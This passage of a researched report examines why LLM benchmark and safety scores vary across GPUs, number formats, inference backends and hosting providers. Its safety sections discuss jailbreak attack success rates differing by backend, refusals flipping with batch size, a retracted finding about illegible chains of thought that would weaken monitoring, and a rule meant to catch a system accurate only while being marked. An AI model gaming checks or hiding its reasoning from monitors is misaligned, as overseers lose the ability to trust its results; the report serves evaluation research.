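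Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If all 27 had failed independently at their average rate of 0.07%, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson's own statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level.

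Voting still helped. Groups of three programs had an average failure rate of 0.004%, roughly 18 times lower than the average for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been nearly 500 times lower than the average for one program.

Knight and Leveson expected people to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. They later found that the faults behind a joint failure often differed. Two programs could contain apparently unrelated errors in different places and still fail on the same inputs.

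The experiment drew sharp criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the main advocates of N-version programming, and from several of his former students. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote their objections and answer them:

- The critics called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA study that published failure rates.
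- The critics cited a UCLA study of six programs in which only one pair among 82 early faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs.
- One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most of its programs make similar errors, while Knight and Leveson had counted it as failing whenever most of its programs failed. They replied that a system which cannot produce a required answer has failed too.

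The reply is one side's account of the dispute, but a later experiment supports it. A NASA group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson claimed only that this assumption was false for their problem and that reliability estimates based on it may be too optimistic, not that separate versions are useless.

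The objection that platforms can make similar errors is stronger when the aim is to find faults. If two platforms fail in different ways, the evaluator will notice that their results differ, but how much this helps depends on whether the evaluator compares logits or benchmark marks. Two wrong logits will usually differ, but each answer is marked only right or wrong, so two wrong answers always get the same mark.

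Platforms can also fail together on hard inputs without sharing a fault. Suppose two platforms each flip 50 of 1,000 answers, from right to wrong or wrong to right, relative to a reference. If the flips were independent, about 2.5 questions would flip on both. The actual number will probably be higher, because when the model's top choices are nearly tied, a small numerical difference can change the answer on any platform. Such near-ties are the likely explanation if the shared flips go in both directions, but if nearly all of them go from right to wrong, the platforms may share a fault. A fault in the reference could produce the same one-sided pattern, so the evaluator should check the reference first.

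Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent. Benchmarks need far less reliability, so an evaluator can at least look for shared errors by experiment.

Language models can now write programs cheaply, which makes the question more practical. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program. If one model wrote the kernels for two platforms, Knight and Leveson's result would give reason to suspect that the kernels share mistakes, although their evidence comes from human programmers.

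### Choosing a reference

The reference must not use the suspected part, so no single choice is best for every suspicion.

| Reference | What it can expose | What it may share with the platform | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 on the same GPU | Effects of 16-bit rounding | The chip, the backend and its libraries | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| FP64 | Rounding errors in FP32 as well | The chip and much of the software | Four times the memory of BF16, and more time |
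| A CPU | Faults in the GPU or its kernels | The model's code and the marking program | Usually far too slow for long answers |
| Bit-accurate emulation of the GPU | A chip that departs from its own design | The GPU's built-in rounding bias | About 40 to 50 seconds for one large matrix multiplication |

FP32 is the most practical reference for a whole benchmark. An FP32 run can show that 16-bit rounding changed a score, but it can't rule out errors in the backend, since a repetition penalty or an extra start token would affect the FP32 run too.

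FP64 is more useful for checking single operations. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the FP64 matrix units in the A100, H100 and B200 follow IEEE 754, unlike the units for shorter formats. The FP64 units add one product at a time and round to nearest by default, and their rounding errors are far too small to matter when checking BF16 or FP32.

Checking against a CPU helped confirm the TPU and Apple faults because a CPU is a different chip and runs different kernels. But CPUs can also be wrong, as the Pentium's floating-point division bug showed.

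For a single operation, the evaluator can also choose inputs whose exact answer is easy to compute. For example, the evaluator can multiply two matrices filled with whole numbers from −8 to 8. No product of two entries is larger than 64, so a sum of 4,096 products cannot exceed 262,144. FP32 can hold every partial total exactly, so any order of addition should give the same FP32 result. A platform that returns anything else has a fault, even if every other platform returns the same wrong number. The test cannot detect rounding bias, because these sums need no rounding.

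### Emulating a GPU on a CPU

A CPU normally rounds differently from a GPU, so a small difference between their results does not show that either is faulty. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by making the CPU imitate the GPU's rounding. They designed their system for auditors who want to check that a company ran the model it claimed to run, rather than a smaller, cheaper one.

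Building the emulator first required finding out which products the matrix unit adds together in one step. The test gives one group of numbers large values that cancel exactly and makes all the others tiny, then repeats the multiplication with the group set to zero. If the unit adds the group separately, the large values cancel before the tiny ones are added, and both runs return the same bits. If it adds all the numbers at once, the large values cause the tiny ones to be shifted out of the register, and the results differ.

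The results matched the block sizes Khattak and Mikaitis found, eight products on the A100 and 16 on the H100. Further tests determined how many bits the hardware keeps, how it rounds and how it treats subnormal numbers.

The emulator's results matched the GPUs' bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices. The emulator took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, the matrix multiplications for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model would take about five seconds, and those for a 10,000-token answer would take about 15 hours. An auditor could check a few tokens or layers this way, but not a whole benchmark.

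If a GPU's result differs from that of a correct emulation, the GPU has not done the calculation its design prescribes. The chip may be defective, or it may have run a different model. Even if the results match, the design itself may still have a rounding bias, and detecting it would require a comparison with FP64.

The emulator must also reproduce the order in which the kernel feeds numbers to the unit. In an example from Badash and colleagues, the L40S and A100 add 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The L40S returns 0 and the A100 returns 0.0020. But they found that the two GPUs' matrix units have the same structure, and such a unit would return 0 if it added all four numbers in one step. The A100 probably ran a kernel that added the two large numbers first, which would make the difference due more to software than to the chips.

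They tested the emulator against kernels they wrote themselves. They have not yet built it into a model, and attention would need further work.

### Does a model trained in BF16 have a truer FP32 version?

Using FP32 or FP64 as the reference assumes that a result closer to exact arithmetic is more correct. On this view, the weights and the model's equations define a mathematical function, and every platform approximates it. Converting BF16 weights to FP32 does not change their values, so an FP32 run uses the same model with less rounding.

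The opposing view is that the rounding was part of the model during training. Training adjusted the weights to give good results in BF16 and may have compensated for some consistent rounding error. Running the model in FP32 would then remove the error but leave the compensation. If so, the correct output is the one from the arithmetic used in training, and a lower score in FP32 would not show that BF16 had inflated the result.

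BF16 does not define a single output, because training and inference usually run on different software, which may add numbers in different orders. This causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another calculates how to change the weights. The second program needs the probability of each answer, but the probabilities it computes differ slightly from those of the first. If the two differ by a random 1% at each token, the probabilities of a 10,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 2.7, since 1% × √10,000 is 1 on a natural-log scale.

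*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a major source of instability in reinforcement learning and attributes the mismatch to numerical precision. Switching from BF16 to FP16, which has finer steps, almost eliminated it and made training faster and more stable. This somewhat favours the first view, because as each program comes closer to exact arithmetic, the two also come closer to each other, whereas using BF16 in both did not make them agree. But these models were trained in FP16 as well as run in it, so the result does not show that a model already trained in BF16 works better in a finer format, or that the finer format represents it more faithfully.

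If training had adapted models strongly to BF16, they should consistently score lower in FP32 than in BF16. The scores Yuan and colleagues report show no such pattern, though a larger experiment could still find a small effect.

The choice of reference therefore depends on the question. Comparing a platform's results with those of a higher-precision run tests whether it computes accurately, while running the model in the format the company serves tests how well the product works for its users. A gap between the two runs would be a property of the product and could be harmless.

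### LayerCast: calculating in FP32 with BF16 weights

Running a model fully in FP32 is expensive, so Yuan and colleagues designed a cheaper method, which they call LayerCast:

1. Load the model's weights in FP32.
2. Convert the weights of the linear layers (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix) to BF16 and store them in that format.
3. When a layer needs its weights, convert them back to FP32, one matrix at a time, and do the multiplication in FP32.

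LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32. Across the different batch sizes and GPU settings, fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged.

Cooper and colleagues point out two weaknesses in LayerCast. The first is that it writes a full FP32 copy of each matrix to memory before using it, so the multiplication reads twice as much data as it would in BF16. This slows the model down, because the speed at which it writes an answer depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights from memory. The second is that results still differ slightly between GPUs, because NVIDIA's library chooses different kernels on different GPUs. The answers usually match only because these differences are too small to change which token the model picks.

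Under LayerCast, the A100 and L40S gave different results for all seven test multiplications, the H100 and L40S for five, and the A100 and H100 for four. In each case, between 88% and 99% of the output elements differed, though only slightly. Complete answers diverged between GPUs on at least one question in five of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest divergence rate was 0.51%.

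### ReproFuse: the same additions on every GPU

Cooper and colleagues then wrote their own kernels, called ReproFuse, which carry out the same additions in the same order on every GPU:

1. The kernel reads small blocks of BF16 weights and converts them to FP32 inside the processor, without writing an FP32 copy to memory.
2. It multiplies and adds with an ordinary instruction called fused multiply-add, which calculates a × b + c and rounds once. IEEE 754 specifies every bit of the result. The kernel does not use the matrix units.
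3. It chooses its settings from the shape of the matrices alone, and never from a speed test on the local GPU.
4. When it splits a long sum into pieces, the number of pieces depends only on the length of the sum. One program adds up each piece in order, and a second kernel adds the pieces in a fixed order.
5. It uses the same settings for every batch size up to 64, so other users' requests do not change the result.

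Cooper and colleagues switched off these rules one at a time to see whether each was necessary. In one test, they added the pieces in whatever order the GPU finished them. Repeating the same calculation 50 times on one GPU gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 cases. Fixing the order made the calculation 4% faster in the median case. In another test, they chose the number of pieces that would keep each GPU busy. For the same multiplication, this meant two pieces on the A100, eight on the L40S and 16 on the H100, because the GPUs have different numbers of processors.

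With all the rules applied, the linear layers produced identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 for all seven test multiplications. Whole evaluations ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast with ReproFuse as with LayerCast, with the largest gains on the L40S. LayerCast also uses FP32, so this doesn't show that ReproFuse is faster than ordinary BF16. Because ReproFuse doesn't use the matrix units, its multiplications took a median of 2.4 times as long as TF32 ones when the model was generating an answer, and 5.6 times as long when it was processing a prompt.

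ReproFuse fixes only the linear layers. The gap between the top two logits was identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of the positions tested. It was identical on either of them and the H100 at only 9.6%, because the H100 used different kernels for attention and other operations. Across all the benchmarks, the remaining differences changed only one text, through the token swap on GSM8K that Cooper and colleagues traced to attention.

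The method should in principle work on any processor that follows IEEE 754, but Cooper and colleagues tested only NVIDIA GPUs and call agreement between different manufacturers' processors an open problem.

### What agreement by design can and cannot reveal

Kernels designed to give identical results on different GPUs make hardware faults much easier to find. With ordinary kernels, almost every output element differs between GPUs, so an evaluator has to decide how much difference is normal. With ReproFuse's linear layers, the normal difference is zero. The evaluator can run the same inputs on two GPUs, compare hashes of the outputs, and treat a single changed bit as a sign that something is wrong. The cause might be a defective chip, a compiler error that affects one type of GPU, or a kernel that has switched to TF32.

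The same comparison cannot detect an error in the kernel itself, however many GPUs it includes. Suppose a programming mistake made ReproFuse skip the last piece of every long sum. All three GPUs would skip it, their hashes would match, and the model's scores might drop by the same amount on each.

Knight and Leveson made a related criticism of the later UCLA method, arguing that it specified the programs' design in such detail that the versions had less room to differ. ReproFuse takes this as far as possible by specifying the place of every addition. An evaluator needs that to check the chips, but to check the kernel they need a version that someone else wrote in a different way, or a comparison with FP64. Cooper and colleagues compared their kernels with FP64 and found errors of about the size expected from FP32 rounding, far smaller than a skipped piece would have caused.

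## What does this mean for published capability and safety scores?

A rounding difference is unlikely to overturn a published result unless the result depends on a few answers. A fault or a hidden software setting can overturn results that depend on many more answers, and can make a model look safer as well as less capable.

### Which claims are at risk?

Suppose a change of platform flips a tenth of the marks on a benchmark between correct and incorrect, in random directions. The resulting shift in the score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, and 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032. A 2-point lead is therefore less than one standard deviation on GPQA Diamond and about seven on MMLU-Pro.

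The measured spreads on GPQA are at least as wide as this calculation suggests. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, each model's GPQA score ranged over 3.5 to 8.6 points across the six backends. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes runs of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, also on GPQA, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant. A claim that one model beats another by 2 points on GPQA would be doubtful even if both ran on the same GPU.

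Testing on more questions doesn't reduce the error that a fault causes. Running both models on the same platform helps only if the fault affects them equally. Ollama's default extra start token and repetition penalty lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score but barely changed Qwen3 4B's. This increased Qwen3's lead from 6.6 points with transformers to 16.5 points with Ollama, even though both models ran on Ollama with identical settings.

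Rounding is also more likely to change longer answers. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, rounding can change only that letter. The measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that moving to another GPU would change roughly 0.3% of these letters in BF16, if near-ties are no more common for them than for other tokens. Hard questions probably produce more near-ties. The long text of a reasoning model will almost certainly change somewhere, so the capability claims most exposed to rounding are narrow leads between reasoning models on small, hard benchmarks.

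### Jailbreak tests

*The Silent Hyperparameter* also includes a small safety experiment using JailbreakBench, a public test of whether adversarial prompts can get a model to comply with harmful requests. The researchers ran two models on the six backends, with 12 seeds each, and recorded the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that worked.

| Backend | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
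|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| transformers | 48.9 | 2.0 |
| llama.cpp | 48.2 | 2.0 |
| LMDeploy | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| SGLang | 47.1 | 2.0 |
| Ollama | 42.9 | 2.0 |

The DeepSeek model was 8.9 points more vulnerable on vLLM than on Ollama. Variation between seeds can't explain this gap, since its standard deviation was at most 1.3 points on any backend, but the choice of requests might. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, so if the researchers used each of them once per seed, the gap amounts to about nine requests. Six sets of 100 independent draws would have a range of nearly 13 points on average. As with the earlier calculations, that is an upper limit, but it means that the model could have complied with different borderline requests on different backends, and the backends might rank differently on a new set of requests.

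Ollama is a special case because of its default settings, which the researchers corrected only on GSM8K and GPQA. Without Ollama, the range falls to 4.7 points. Ollama's low attack success rate may come from the same settings that lowered its mathematics score. A repetition penalty that spoils a mathematical solution could also spoil a harmful answer, and the marking program might then count the attack as a failure.

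A fault that damages a model's answers could make the model look both less able to do something dangerous and better at refusing. Both errors would favour releasing the model. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and one backend, but it is a reason to read the answers when a platform gives an unusually good safety score.

### Refusals and batch size

Kadadekar (2026) ran a larger set of experiments that changed only the batch size, reported in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. Kadadekar first tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and more than 31,000 scored answers. Changing the batch size changed 0.51% of the scores on safety prompts and 0.14% of those on ordinary questions, which suggested that refusals were unusually fragile.

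Most of that difference came from the marking program. Kadadekar read 63 answers whose marks had changed, and only 17 showed a real change of behaviour. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the program had marked wrongly. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although this figure depends on one person's judgement.

In a second experiment with 15 models, refusals did not generally change more than other answers. Refusals changed at a rate of zero to 2.39%, depending on the model. The type of safety training a model had received did not predict this rate, but how often its text changed did, with a correlation of 0.91. An evaluator could therefore use harmless prompts to find which models need the closest checks.

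The direction of the changes was also inconsistent. In the second experiment, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. A third experiment varied which other requests shared the batch, and 28 of 31 changes went towards compliance. It showed no overall effect, but it could not have detected a shift smaller than 4.7 points, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that requests had shared a batch.

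In the last experiment, which isolated the arithmetic, Kadadekar took 55 cases in which the mark had changed before and ran them again on an H100. The mark changed again in 22 cases with vLLM's standard kernels and in none with its batch-invariant kernels. The drop to zero is good evidence that the order of addition was responsible, but 22 out of 55 isn't an estimate of how often refusals change, because the cases were already known to be unstable.

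Quantising a model to 4 or 8 bits changes the weights themselves, so the evaluator is testing a slightly different model. Kadadekar cites earlier work in which such compression altered safety behaviour without much effect on ordinary benchmarks. To separate the effect of changed weights from that of changed arithmetic, an evaluator can run the original and the compressed weights in FP32. Any difference that remains comes from the weights. Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that a model refuses in one format and answers in another, and their search covered both kinds of change. Moving from BF16 to FP16 mostly changes the arithmetic, while moving to 8-bit integers also changes the weights.

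### A 5% limit on harmful answers

Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of a set of 500 test prompts. The model gives 22 harmful answers (4.4%) on platform A and passes, but gives 28 (5.6%) on platform B and fails. Ten prompts lead to a harmful answer only on B, and four only on A.

A ten-to-four split has a p-value of 0.18 in the paired test from the section on replication, so the platforms may not differ in general tendency. Neither verdict is secure anyway, because the 95% intervals, 2.6% to 6.2% on A and 3.6% to 7.6% on B, both include 5%.

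The number of prompts needed depends on the question. The table shows how many would give an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level, assuming the observed rates are the true ones.

| Question | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Do A and B differ? | about 1,500 |
| Is the rate on A below 5%? | about 10,000 |
| Is the rate on B above 5%? | about 10,700 |

Showing that the platforms differ takes far fewer prompts than showing which side of the limit either one is on. Most of the random error from the choice of prompts cancels when the platforms are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with a fixed limit, and both rates here are only 0.6 points from the limit.

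If 10,000 prompts are too many, the company can set a stricter pass criterion instead. With 500 prompts, it could require the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harmful-answer rate to be below 5%, which allows at most 16 harmful answers (3.2%). Both platforms would fail. To allow for a shift of up to 1.2 percentage points on an untested platform, it could require an upper bound below 3.8%, which allows at most 11 harmful answers.

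Kadadekar's rates help show whether such a case is realistic. At 0.16%, changing the batch size would alter about one answer in 500. At the highest rate in the 15-model experiment, it would alter about 12 in 500, close to the 14 in the example. Batch size alone would therefore rarely move a model across a limit unless the model was already very near it. A gap like the one on JailbreakBench could move a model across a limit from several points away.

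If the two platforms really differ, the model should be judged by its result on the platform the public will use. A company that serves a model on several platforms should apply the limit to the worst result among them.

### The same model from different companies

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so many companies serve the same model on their own platforms. Researchers often use these models through OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of several hosts. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested how this routing affects a common social science task. They had eight models classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature zero, across 33 hosts.

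Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of the sentences received the same label every time. This is a strict test, since a sentence whose label changes on only 1% of requests has about a 37% chance of passing. On the researchers' own hardware, though, every sentence received the same label every time.

For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within a single host, so using only one host would not have made the labels reproducible. Changes in batch size on busy servers are a plausible cause, but a host may also run several kinds of GPU or update its software without telling its customers.

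Other differences between hosts last longer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models an economics exam and needed answers of up to 32,000 tokens, but the two hosts that OpenRouter listed for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 cut answers off at 4,096 and 16,000. A limit like this would lower the score on every run, as a numerical bias would, and would most affect hard questions that need long answers.

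*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses one of the first systematic comparisons of the same model across hosts. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on AIME 2025 through each of 11 hosts. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure had 80% and CompactifAI had 36.7%. A Microsoft engineer said Azure was running an old version of vLLM, which ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. Azure fixed this and reached 93.3% within days. CompactifAI sells compressed models, so it was probably serving different weights.

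A year later Artificial Analysis (2026) turned the comparison into a regular index. It runs each model on its own servers as a reference and gives every host's score as a percentage of that result. The first edition found several causes of low scores:

- Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off so early that they scored half the reference or less on a set of hard academic questions.
- Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of tool calls (requests by the model to use another program), compared with 37% for the reference, because hosts read and format these calls differently.
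- Some hosts produced far less reasoning than the reference at the same setting.

By contrast, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* showed the 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b scoring between 78% and 104% of the reference.

The index's error bars are based on the variation between repeats, so they leave out the effect of which questions it uses. One of the three tests has only 25 questions, so a single question that a host always gets wrong lowers that host's score on the test by 4 points.

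Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, publishes tests for companies that want to serve them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange benchmark scores users had reported to wrong decoding settings. The company then enforced the temperature and a related sampling setting on its own service, but wide gaps between its service and other hosts remained. Its test suite now includes AIME 2025 because long answers can reveal memory faults and compression damage that short ones don't.

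vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such gap to its causes. A developer ran Moonshot's tool-call test on vLLM and got 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The software had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, inserted stray formatting code into some prompts, and rejected calls whose labels differed slightly from the official format. After corrections to the prompt template, about 1,000 calls were valid. Most of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents by restricting which tokens the model may choose.

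None of these explanations involves rounding. Every large gap between hosts that somebody traced came from a setting, a limit, a prompt or a parser. This doesn't prove the hosts' arithmetic is sound, because gaps this large would make a small numerical fault hard to detect. Nils Durner, for example, reports differences of 10 points or more between two machines in security tests of gpt-oss-20b, but the machines had different GPUs and different backends. Among safety tests, Kadadekar's experiment with batch-invariant kernels most clearly separates arithmetic from configuration, and the effect it isolated was small.

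### A safety finding that did not survive a change of host

Some safety researchers hope to supervise reasoning models by reading their chains of thought. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek R1 and some similar models often filled their chains of thought with nonsensical phrases and random words, then gave coherent answers. Illegible reasoning would make this kind of supervision harder.

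In April 2026, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on a different host, changing nothing else. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original experiment, 29.4% of the answers scored above 7, and in the new one none scored above 5. Both hosts appeared to use the same 8-bit format, so a reader would not have expected this difference from the format's name.

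Jose conceded that the results were "contaminated by bad inference setups" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, as quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your …*. Nobody has identified what was wrong with the first host, so this could be a numerical fault, a bad setting or something else. Still, one run on a second platform was enough to undermine a published safety result, and repeating the experiment on the first host would probably have confirmed it.

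### Which details do evaluators give?

An evaluator can describe its own runs in detail. For gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists the eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, the exact version of SGLang, the version of NVIDIA's CUDA software, the 4-bit format of most of the weights, the use of BF16 for attention, and the main launch settings. Another evaluator can use this information to repeat the reference run on the same platform or deliberately change one part of it. The hosts' platforms are harder to describe because an outside evaluator depends on each company to disclose its hardware and software.

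Organisations that run benchmarks often don't report even the prompt or the temperature. When Epoch AI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, it measured 55% (±3 points), while Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch AI suspected that different evaluation settings caused the gap, but could not identify them because of this lack of reporting. More recently, it has found that developers' GPQA scores match independent runs, so a gap like this is not typical.

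The same details matter in a system card, the report in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of processor, and in 2025 its evaluations missed a fault that affected only one of them. A Claude model's score can therefore be hard to interpret unless the card lists the processor and number format used. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter reports a prompt that Claude always answered correctly through Amazon's service but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's own. Another commenter suspects the chips are the cause, but nobody tested that explanation. One prompt can't show a difference in overall ability, but a reader who sees only one published score couldn't notice any such difference.

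### Compared with the harness

The program around a model can affect its score far more than the model's arithmetic does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles that a model has to explore without instructions. The model plays through a harness, a program that passes it the puzzle's state, manages the record of earlier moves and carries out its actions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long histories.

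That is a difference of 37.2 points, while switching from H100s to A100s changed the average score by 0.14 points in tests by Kübler and colleagues. The models and tests are too different for an exact comparison, and rounding may matter more in long interactive tasks than in short answers. Still, if two scores for the same model differ by ten points, an evaluator should compare the harnesses, prompts and output limits before suspecting the processors.

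The harness effect is also easier to handle than Ollama's repetition penalty, which came with no label. The foundation labelled both scores, so a reader can compare GPT-6 Astra with other models on the standard harness and ignore the higher figure.

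## What do reproducibility standards ask for, and what do papers report?

Most reproducibility standards ask authors to share their code and describe how they ran it. They rarely ask for results from a second platform or set a limit on how far two results may differ. The main exception is MLPerf, an industry speed test that compares every submission with a reference accuracy. Many papers don't name the inference backend.

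### Conference checklists and artifact badges

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. In the 2025 version, authors must state whether the paper gives the type of processor, the memory and the running time. Under the guidelines on shared code, they should provide the exact command and environment needed to reproduce the results. The checklist has no question specifically about the number format or the inference backend, and none about repeating the results on a second platform. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason.

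The checklist asks for error bars and the sources of variation they cover, but authors choose those sources. An author who ran 64 seeds on one faulty platform could truthfully give a satisfactory answer to every question.

The ACM awards badges to papers. Some certify that the code is public or that reviewers got it to work. The "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated" badges follow the ACM definitions of reproducibility given at the start, and neither requires different hardware. Results don't have to be identical, but they must agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and the differences must not change the paper's main claims. That is reasonable for an organisation covering all of computing, but it leaves reviewers to decide whether a 2-point drop on a benchmark matters. "Results Replicated" protects best against an error in the original software, because the second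 team writes its own.

In 2022, Raff and Farris objected that conferences had adopted checkboxes about code without studying whether the checkboxes worked. They wanted explicit guidelines for reviewers and separate conference tracks for research on reproducibility.

### MLPerf: any hardware, one accuracy target

MLPerf Inference measures how fast computer systems run trained models. Companies submit results from their own hardware to MLCommons, the consortium that runs the test. Since a company could gain speed by calculating less accurately, the rules also set a minimum accuracy. In the 2025 rounds, the "closed" division, which is meant for direct comparisons, worked as follows:

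1. MLCommons supplied the model, the dataset, a reference program and the accuracy that program had reached, usually in FP32.
2. Submitters could write their own kernels and use shorter number formats, but they could not retrain the model.
3. A standard program called LoadGen sent the questions. In one mode it covered the whole dataset to measure accuracy, and in another it measured speed.
4. The system had to reach at least 99% of the reference accuracy, or 99.9% in the stricter version of some tasks.
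5. A further test compared some of the answers from the speed run with those from the accuracy run, to catch a system that was accurate only while being marked.

Submitters also had to describe their processors and software. The rules accept differences caused by rounding and the order of floating-point operations, so results don't have to match bit for bit. For one language model, Llama 2 70B, the answers also had to average at least 90% of the reference length. A similar rule would have flagged Ollama's GPQA answers, which were thousands of tokens shorter than the reference.

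MLPerf's 99% threshold is a share of the reference score. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the reference was 76.46%, so a system needed 75.70% and could lose 0.76 points, or 382 of the 50,000 test images. If 1% of the images changed between correct and incorrect, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.045 points, so a consistent loss of 0.7 points would be easy to detect but would still pass. MLPerf allows this small bias in exchange for speed. For most tasks the threshold is also only a minimum, so a fault that raises the score passes.

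The same rule gives mixed results when applied to the scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, with transformers as the reference:

| Backend | GSM8K (minimum 77.69%) | GPQA (minimum 33.00%) |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 (reference) | 33.33 (reference) |
| vLLM | 78.32, pass | 33.84, pass |
| llama.cpp | 78.24, pass | 31.82, fail |
| SGLang | 78.24, pass | 31.31, fail |
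| LMDeploy | 73.54, fail | 35.86, pass |
| Ollama | 61.87, fail | 27.27, fail |

Under the 1% rule, only the two backends that had added an extra start token fail on GSM8K. On GPQA, the reference answered 66 questions correctly, and 1% of 66 is less than one, so a backend fails if it gets even one fewer right. Llama.cpp and SGLang fail there by margins that chance could easily produce. A fixed percentage threshold therefore works only on a benchmark large enough to measure a difference of that size.

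MLPerf also depends on its reference program. If that program marked answers wrongly, every submitter would aim for the wrong accuracy target. A new model has no established reference accuracy, so the paper introducing it would have to supply one.

### Guidance for evaluators

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to report which processor they used or to repeat a benchmark on a second one.

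AI institutes and offices from ten governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings, along with "any known serving details". It doesn't list the processor or ask for a second platform, but it warns that quantisation, bugs in the inference engine and badly configured prompt templates can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in the overall score.

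The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check that early results are "broadly consistent" with published ones. This is an easy form of replication, since the published results probably came from a different platform. But the check is meant for the exploratory set, which the guidance suggests might have two to five questions. On five GSM8K questions, the DeepSeek model would average 3.9 correct answers with transformers and 3.1 with Ollama, so the check would usually miss even the 16.6-point gap. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take about 55 questions. It would be better to make the comparison in the larger trial runs that the guidance also recommends before the full evaluation.

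| Standard | Processor | Number format and backend | Second platform | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Type, memory and running time | Only as part of the software environment | No | None |
| ACM badges | No fixed requirement | No fixed requirement | A second team for some badges, but not a second platform | Left to reviewers |
| MLPerf Inference, closed division | Yes | Yes | Comparison with a reference score | 99% or 99.9% of the reference |
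| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Not listed | Provider and known serving details | Comparison with published scores | "Broadly consistent" |

According to the same guidance, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. A developer could probably meet such a general requirement with repeat runs, unless the regulator asks for more.

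### What 9,018 papers disclosed

*The Silent Hyperparameter* also surveys what authors report. The researchers collected more than 35,000 papers accepted by five major conferences from 2023 to 2025 and removed clearly unrelated ones with a keyword search. They then ran the full text of the rest through a language model, Qwen3-235B, which identified 9,018 papers whose authors had run open text-generation models. The researchers describe this as local use, but their instructions to Qwen3-235B also allowed papers that used open models through a hosting company.

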